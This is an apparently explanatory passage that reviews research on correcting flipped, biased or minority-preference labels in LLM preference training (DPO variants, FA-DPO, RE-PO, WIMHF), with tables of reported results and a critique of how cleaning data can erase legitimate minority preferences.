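Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2-large complete film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier to label the better completions. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 training steps, completions received an average classifier score of 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO. The rDPO score matched that of DPO trained on clean labels. The test was ideal for rDPO because the flips were random, the researchers chose the rate, and they had removed pairs whose completions scored almost equally well.

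Results on conversations are less clear. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's conversations and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Part of that rise may be chance variation between training runs or in GPT-4's judgments, since flipped labels shouldn't improve a model and Dr. DPO's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Dr. DPO's ranking accuracy was only 2.6 points higher than DPO's without flips and 3.6 points higher with them.

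The study by Wang and colleagues covers more methods and uses a newer judge, GPT-5. The methods include IPO, which replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one and does not account for flipped labels. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred Llama-3.2-3B's responses after preference training to those it gave before.

| Method | Conversations, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | Reddit summaries, 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
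|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

The original labels already contained errors, so 0% here means no added flips. cDPO was no better than DPO, which fits the argument that smoothing shrinks the gap a second time. rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO lost much less performance than DPO when 20% of labels were flipped. For Llama, UDPO had the highest average of the three, but only by 0.6 points over Dr. DPO. Dr. DPO did clearly better on summaries with 40% flips. For Qwen-3-1.7B, UDPO's average lead was 2.8 points.

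Errors in the original labels can't fully explain the gains without added flips, although Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to them. IPO, which doesn't correct for flips, beat DPO by 14 points on the summaries and matched the three best corrections. DPO lost only 8 points when the researchers flipped a fifth of the labels, so the original errors would have to be very common to explain a 14-point gap. It seems more likely that DPO's loss function suited this task badly, although the researchers tuned each method's settings. IPO also came close to UDPO on UltraFeedback, where Llama-3.1-8B's win rate without added flips was 65.4% with DPO, 72.7% with IPO and 74.3% with UDPO.

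*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested label flips on safety data. Its method limits the influence of the highest-loss pairs in each batch throughout training. After the first 30% of training, it also partly reverses the labels of a few pairs that strongly contradict the model's ranking. Unlike rDPO, it doesn't treat every pair the same way.

The experiments used Pythia-2.8B, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs labeled for which response is safer. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates. MD-Judge, a separate classifier, measured attack success, the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response. All figures are percentages.

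| Method | Wins, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Attack success, 0% flips | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

CompassDPO also ranked first at every flip rate under a second safety classifier, Nemotron Safety Guard. Dr. DPO was close behind, but rDPO, which had nearly matched Dr. DPO in the GPT-5 comparison, was barely better than DPO. The best correction evidently depends on the model and the task. Each of the four papers also ranks its own method first overall, and language models or classifiers, not people, judged all of these comparisons.

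Liu and colleagues conclude that CompassDPO handles increasing label flips better. The attack success rates support this, rising by 9 points for CompassDPO, 12 for DPO and 15 for Dr. DPO. But CompassDPO's win rate fell more than DPO's, by 4.8 points compared with 2.4. DPO had produced a smaller gain that could be lost, raising the model's win rate by only 4 points before the flips. CompassDPO's win rate was 15.7 points above DPO's before any labels were flipped and 13.3 points above it afterwards, so most of its advantage doesn't come from handling the added flips.

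## Preference errors that follow a pattern

Random label flips weaken the preferences a model learns, but they don't add new ones. If annotators' errors mostly favour one kind of answer, the model learns to favour it too, and more labels with the same bias won't correct this.

### Errors at random and errors in one direction

Suppose annotators judge 1,000 pairs in which one response is accurate and the other isn't. The accurate response is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. Without errors, annotators would choose the accurate response 80% of the time in both halves.

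The table shows the effect of errors that reverse 100 labels, either at random or always in favor of the longer response. The last two columns give the points a Bradley-Terry model learns to award for accuracy and for length.

| Errors | Accurate response wins when longer | Accurate response wins when shorter | Points for accuracy | Points for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 1.39 | 0 |
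| 100 at random | 370 of 500 | 370 of 500 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 100 towards longer answers | 420 of 500 | 320 of 500 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

In the last row, the errors reverse a fifth of the 500 votes for shorter responses. The points for accuracy and length must then add up to $\ln(420/80)$ and differ by $\ln(320/180)$, so accuracy gets 1.12 points and length gets 0.54.

Both kinds of error weaken the preference for accuracy by a similar amount, but after the one-sided errors, the model also picks the longer of two equally accurate responses 63% of the time. DPO can magnify this preference for length. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.54 points for the longer response multiplies its odds over the shorter one by more than 200 at the optimum.

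Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (*BA-DPO*, 2026) studied a one-sided bias of this kind by signing each response with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, and simulating 60 annotators who on average favoured some names. The model used favoured and other names equally often before DPO, but used favoured names 96% of the time afterwards.

Their remedy adds a bias $\theta_k$ for each annotator $k$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

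$$P_k(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r_a - r_b + \theta_k(\delta_a - \delta_b)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 otherwise. The correction removed 81–95% of the planted shift. On MultiPref, which has real annotators, it removed about half of the extra length that DPO caused.

However, the method can't establish that the lean was a mistake. Adding a constant to every annotator's bias and subtracting it from the reward for the attribute leaves the predicted votes unchanged. Developers can therefore use votes to tell whether one annotator favours length more than another, but not whether length deserves any reward. The 420 and 320 wins in the table could equally come from annotators who made no errors and valued length at 0.54 points. Ferrara and colleagues accept that the developer has to decide whether the lean was a mistake.

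### Where the errors cluster

Close pairs are the most obvious place to find errors, since the Bradley-Terry formula predicts almost even votes on them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even trained annotators struggled to choose confidently when a pair was ambiguous or depended on context.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, measured this on Anthropic's conversations. They trained ten reward models and sorted held-out pairs by the average gap between the models' scores for the two responses. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 96% of the pairs with the largest gaps in the label's favour, but on only 54% of those with gaps near zero. Judged against GPT-4, then, labels on close pairs were hardly better than chance. These labels do limited harm, because conflicting labels on similar pairs teach the model a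 gap near zero, which is about right.

Errors that follow length are worse, but they are hard to distinguish from a reasonable preference for fuller answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs of known quality, and the better ones were usually longer. The researchers then regenerated the worse outputs to reverse the length order and had returning annotators judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the annotators' above-chance preference for better outputs was associated with length, though they caution that this need not be bias. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) gives clearer cause for concern. The preferred clinical answers were systematically longer, and preference was associated with lower scores on safety-critical criteria.

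Other data show weaker effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest length bias and little difference in refusals between chosen and rejected responses. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing models, attributes many such effects to tendencies in human judgment rather than annotation errors. Errors can also be concentrated among particular annotators, as with the inconsistent annotators who gave lower harm ratings.

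### Finding the pattern without guessing it first

A developer who suspects a length bias can test for it, but may not think to test for a dislike of refusals. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method that finds features like these automatically.

WIMHF converts each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that must reconstruct its input from a few active features, learns 32 features that describe these differences. About four are active for any one pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results correlate with the feature.

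The last step estimates how well each feature predicts people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ prevents the coefficient for a feature such as "gives more examples" from reflecting only a preference for length. The coefficients still describe correlations and don't prove that a feature caused an annotator's choice.

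Across seven datasets, the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model did. They also fit annotators' written reasons fairly well. In 5,000 pairs from the Community Alignment dataset, a language model matched 60.4% of the reasons to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for the same number of inactive features chosen at random.

The datasets often contradict one another. The table includes votes from Reddit and from LMArena, a website where users choose between two models' answers.

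| Feature of the response | Preferred in | Disliked in |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a violent or illegal request (any request for LMArena) | Anthropic conversations | LMArena |
| Flippant jokes | Reddit, LMArena | Anthropic conversations |
| Informal tone | LMArena | PRISM |
| Critical stance | Reddit | Community Alignment |

Developers commonly mix such datasets. Opposite preferences may then cancel out, or the model may learn to apply each preference to prompts like those in the dataset it came from. Either can happen without annotation errors, because a joke that suits Reddit can be unwelcome in a reply to someone asking for serious advice.

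Sensible votes can also form a pattern that misleads a model. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The annotators' politics probably don't explain this, since 75% described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of those prompts. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalize the subject even where it is relevant.

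The largest effect in LMArena was a dislike of refusals, which lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. The researchers reversed up to 1,000 of these labels and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose about fivefold, from 8.9% to 46.2%. The reported gain of 37% is in percentage points.

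Guessing would score 25% on this test. Random flips alone would bring a model down towards that score, not far below it, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing the labels did not measurably harm other abilities, but the model trained on them still chose wrongly on more than half of the safety questions. Movva and colleagues call this cleaning, although many of the reversed votes were probably not mistakes. Users who asked for toxic content presumably wanted it, and the developer overruled them for safety.

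### A flip probability for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose FA-DPO, which replaces the single flip rate of earlier corrections with one for each pair. If $p$ is the probability that the recorded winner deserved to win, the probability of seeing that record is

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p), \qquad \varepsilon_x = \sigma(\omega \cdot h(x) + \omega_0)$$

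The flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ depends on six features $h(x)$ of the pair: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the model, and DPO scores. Training first warms up the flip model, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

For each record, training pushes the gap towards the recorded winner with a strength of

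$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p\,(1-p)}{\varepsilon_x + (1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}$$

Suppose the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.12. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards that response with a strength of 0.88. FA-DPO pushes with a strength of 0.60 if the estimated chance that the label was flipped is 5%, and 0.05 if it is 40%. If the estimate is above 50%, FA-DPO pushes the model towards the other response.

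This handles errors that cluster on difficult pairs, but not the lean towards long answers in the opening example. All six features stay the same if the two responses swap places, so the flip model can learn that pairs with a large length difference contain many errors, but not that the errors favour the longer response. If every pair in the example has a similar length difference, and FA-DPO estimates the overall flip rate correctly at 10%, the points for accuracy rise from 1.12 to 1.62, but the points for length also rise, from 0.54 to 0.89.

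The experiments don't test one-sided errors of this kind either. Xu and colleagues simulated the flips with a randomly initialized model that used similar features, and reversed every pair with a flip probability of at least 0.8. The table shows results for Pythia-1B. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly, and wins are the share of comparisons in which DeepSeek-V3 preferred the trained model to the same model before preference training. All figures are percentages.

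| Data and method | Accuracy, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | Wins, 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 56.4 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback, cDPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 69.8 |
| HH_Golden, DPO | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 | 87.0 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| HH_Golden, cDPO | 99.2 | 82.5 | 60.9 | 88.4 | 62.3 | 49.1 |
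| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 88.7 | 82.9 | 78.6 |

FA-DPO hardly lost accuracy, even with 40% of labels reversed. It also did well with larger models. With Llama-3.1-8B and the same share of labels reversed, it won 68.5% of comparisons, while DPO won 56.1%. On HH_Golden, whose chosen and rejected responses differ sharply, patterned flips of 10% of the labels cut DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%. Random flips at that rate did far less harm in the experiments described earlier, though those used other data and models.

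Only the results without added flips test FA-DPO on errors already in the data. In those results, its win rate was about the same as DPO's on UltraFeedback and less than two points higher on HH_Golden. UltraFeedback's labels also come from language models, so the results on it are weak evidence about human errors. Most of the evidence for FA-DPO therefore comes from added errors similar to those the method assumes.

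### A reliability for each annotator

*RE-PO* lets the error rate depend on the annotator instead. Each annotator $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, the share of her labels that are correct. Training alternates between judging the labels and learning from them, a procedure known as expectation-maximization. It begins by estimating the probability that label $i$ is correct:

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\,\eta_k}{p_i\,\eta_k + (1-p_i)(1-\eta_k)}$$

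where $p_i$ is the probability that the current model gives to the recorded winner. The method then updates the language model with a weighted loss, and sets each annotator's reliability to the average $w_i$ of her $N_k$ labels:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[w_i \ln p_i + (1-w_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big], \qquad \eta_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i \in k} w_i$$

In practice, a running average over small batches of data replaces the full recalculation of $\eta_k$.

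Suppose again that the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.12. If the annotator's reliability is 0.95, $w_i$ is 0.72, so the label outweighs the model's low probability. If it is 0.60, $w_i$ is only 0.17. With the DPO loss, the push towards the recorded winner is $w_i - p_i$, which is 0.60 for the first annotator and 0.05 for the second. These match the FA-DPO figures because the two methods use the same formula, with $1-\eta_k$ in place of $\varepsilon_x$. Training turns towards the opposite response only if the annotator's reliability is below one half, although the *RE-PO* paper describes a low $w_i$ as having this effect.

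The researchers trained models on the votes of MultiPref's 227 annotators and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares their answers with reference answers. The length-adjusted win rate for Llama-3-8B was 36.7% with DPO and 41.1% with RE-PO. For Mistral-7B, it was 28.8% with DPO and 31.8% with RE-PO.

It isn't clear that knowing who cast each vote produced these gains. On data based on UltraFeedback, which doesn't identify annotators, the researchers treated all the labels as one person's, and RE-PO still improved Llama by 3.3 points and Mistral by 7.0. Training on MultiPref with a single shared reliability would show how much a separate estimate for each annotator adds. The 7-point gain also depended on starting the reliability at 0.90. The three other starting values the researchers tried gave gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points.

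The reliability estimates were accurate in a simulation where the researchers treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added random errors. This was a favourable test because random errors don't form a consistent alternative preference.

### Reversing labels that a reward model rejects

A simpler approach is to train a reward model on all the labels and look for labels it rejects, meaning pairs where it scores the recorded loser higher. The model can reject labels from its own training data because it learns the pattern that most similar pairs follow. The ten models that Wang and colleagues trained rejected, on average, about 25% of the labels in Anthropic's conversations. Some rejections look plainly right. In one conversation, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test. One response offered several strategies and the other said only "That's a tough one", yet the second was the recorded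 winner.

The effect of reversing suspicious labels depended on the subject. GPT-4-turbo judged 100 comparisons per subject between a model trained this way and one trained with ordinary RLHF. On harmlessness, the model trained with reversed labels won 66, lost 10 and tied the rest. On helpfulness, each model won 20.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (*RLTHF*, 2025) used the same idea to prepare data for a wider study of how to combine human and AI labels. They reversed every label that their reward model rejected, which was 25% of the labels in Anthropic's conversations (HH-RLHF) and 20% in the Reddit summaries (TL;DR). They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with DPO on the original and the altered labels, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the trained models' answers with those from before DPO.

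| Labels | HH-RLHF, win rate | TL;DR, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Rejected labels reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts for each dataset, the gain of 4.7 points is too large to be chance variation between prompts, but the gain of 0.8 could be. The researchers conclude that reversal corrected more labels than it made wrong. That conclusion is reasonable for HH-RLHF if Claude's judgment is the standard.

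The rest of the study used the altered labels as human feedback. Its main finding is that 6–7% of the human labels, chosen carefully and combined with AI labels, can match full human annotation. The share might need to be larger with real annotators, because a reward model can more easily predict labels that another reward model has made more uniform.

### Errors or minority preferences

A label that contradicts the general pattern may be a mistake or an unusual preference, and much of the evidence used to justify cleaning the data would look the same either way. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained only on the most suspicious 20% of labels did worse than guessing on held-out data. A model trained on the same examples with the labels reversed did about as well as one trained on ordinary data. They took this as a sign that the original labels were wrong.

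Suppose nobody makes a mistake, but 75% of votes come from people who prefer short answers and 25% from people who prefer long ones. A reward model that can't tell the two groups apart will learn to prefer short answers, which contradicts the other 25% of votes. A second model trained only on those contradicted votes will match 25% of held-out votes. If the contradicted votes are reversed before training, it will match 75%.

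GPT-4's judgments are better evidence, because GPT-4 was not trained on these labels. It agreed with only 16% of the labels that the reward models rejected most strongly. Reversing all the labels in that group would still make about one in six wrong, judged by GPT-4. GPT-4 may also share the majority's preferences.

RE-PO runs the same risk with whole annotators. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs to bulleted lists, while most prefer lists. If a dataset contained only pairs comparing the two formats, and all annotators always voted for the format they preferred, RE-PO would fit the votes perfectly by giving the majority a reliability of 1 and the minority 0. It would then treat each vote for paragraphs as further evidence for lists, turning an 82–18 split into a unanimous preference for lists.

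Real datasets are more varied, but an annotator with unusual tastes can still lose influence on unrelated questions. If she always opposes the majority on the tenth of pairs decided by format, and votes correctly on 90% of the rest, her estimated reliability would be about 0.81 instead of 0.90. When she spots an error that the model has missed, and the model gives her choice a probability of 0.12, her vote pushes the model toward that choice with a strength of 0.25 instead of 0.43.

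The *RE-PO* paper describes the MultiPref annotators with low reliability as noisy. But most of the MultiPref disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined came from vague requests and individual preferences, so some of these annotators may well have been reliable.

Two tests on data with known disagreement suggest caution. In VariErr, as described earlier, deleting the least-supported labels would have removed more valid labels than errors. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues used up to 16 of each frequent annotator's conversations to estimate whether she preferred paragraphs or lists, which improved predictions of her other votes. The gain was small, at most 1.1 points of AUROC, but random errors would not have produced it.

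Before reversing any votes, developers could check more directly by asking annotators to vote again, without seeing their original choices, on a mix of comparisons where the reward model rejected their vote and comparisons where it accepted it. A few hundred repeated votes would give a rough estimate of how many settled preferences the cleaning would reverse, and a short written reason with each would help identify repeated misunderstandings.
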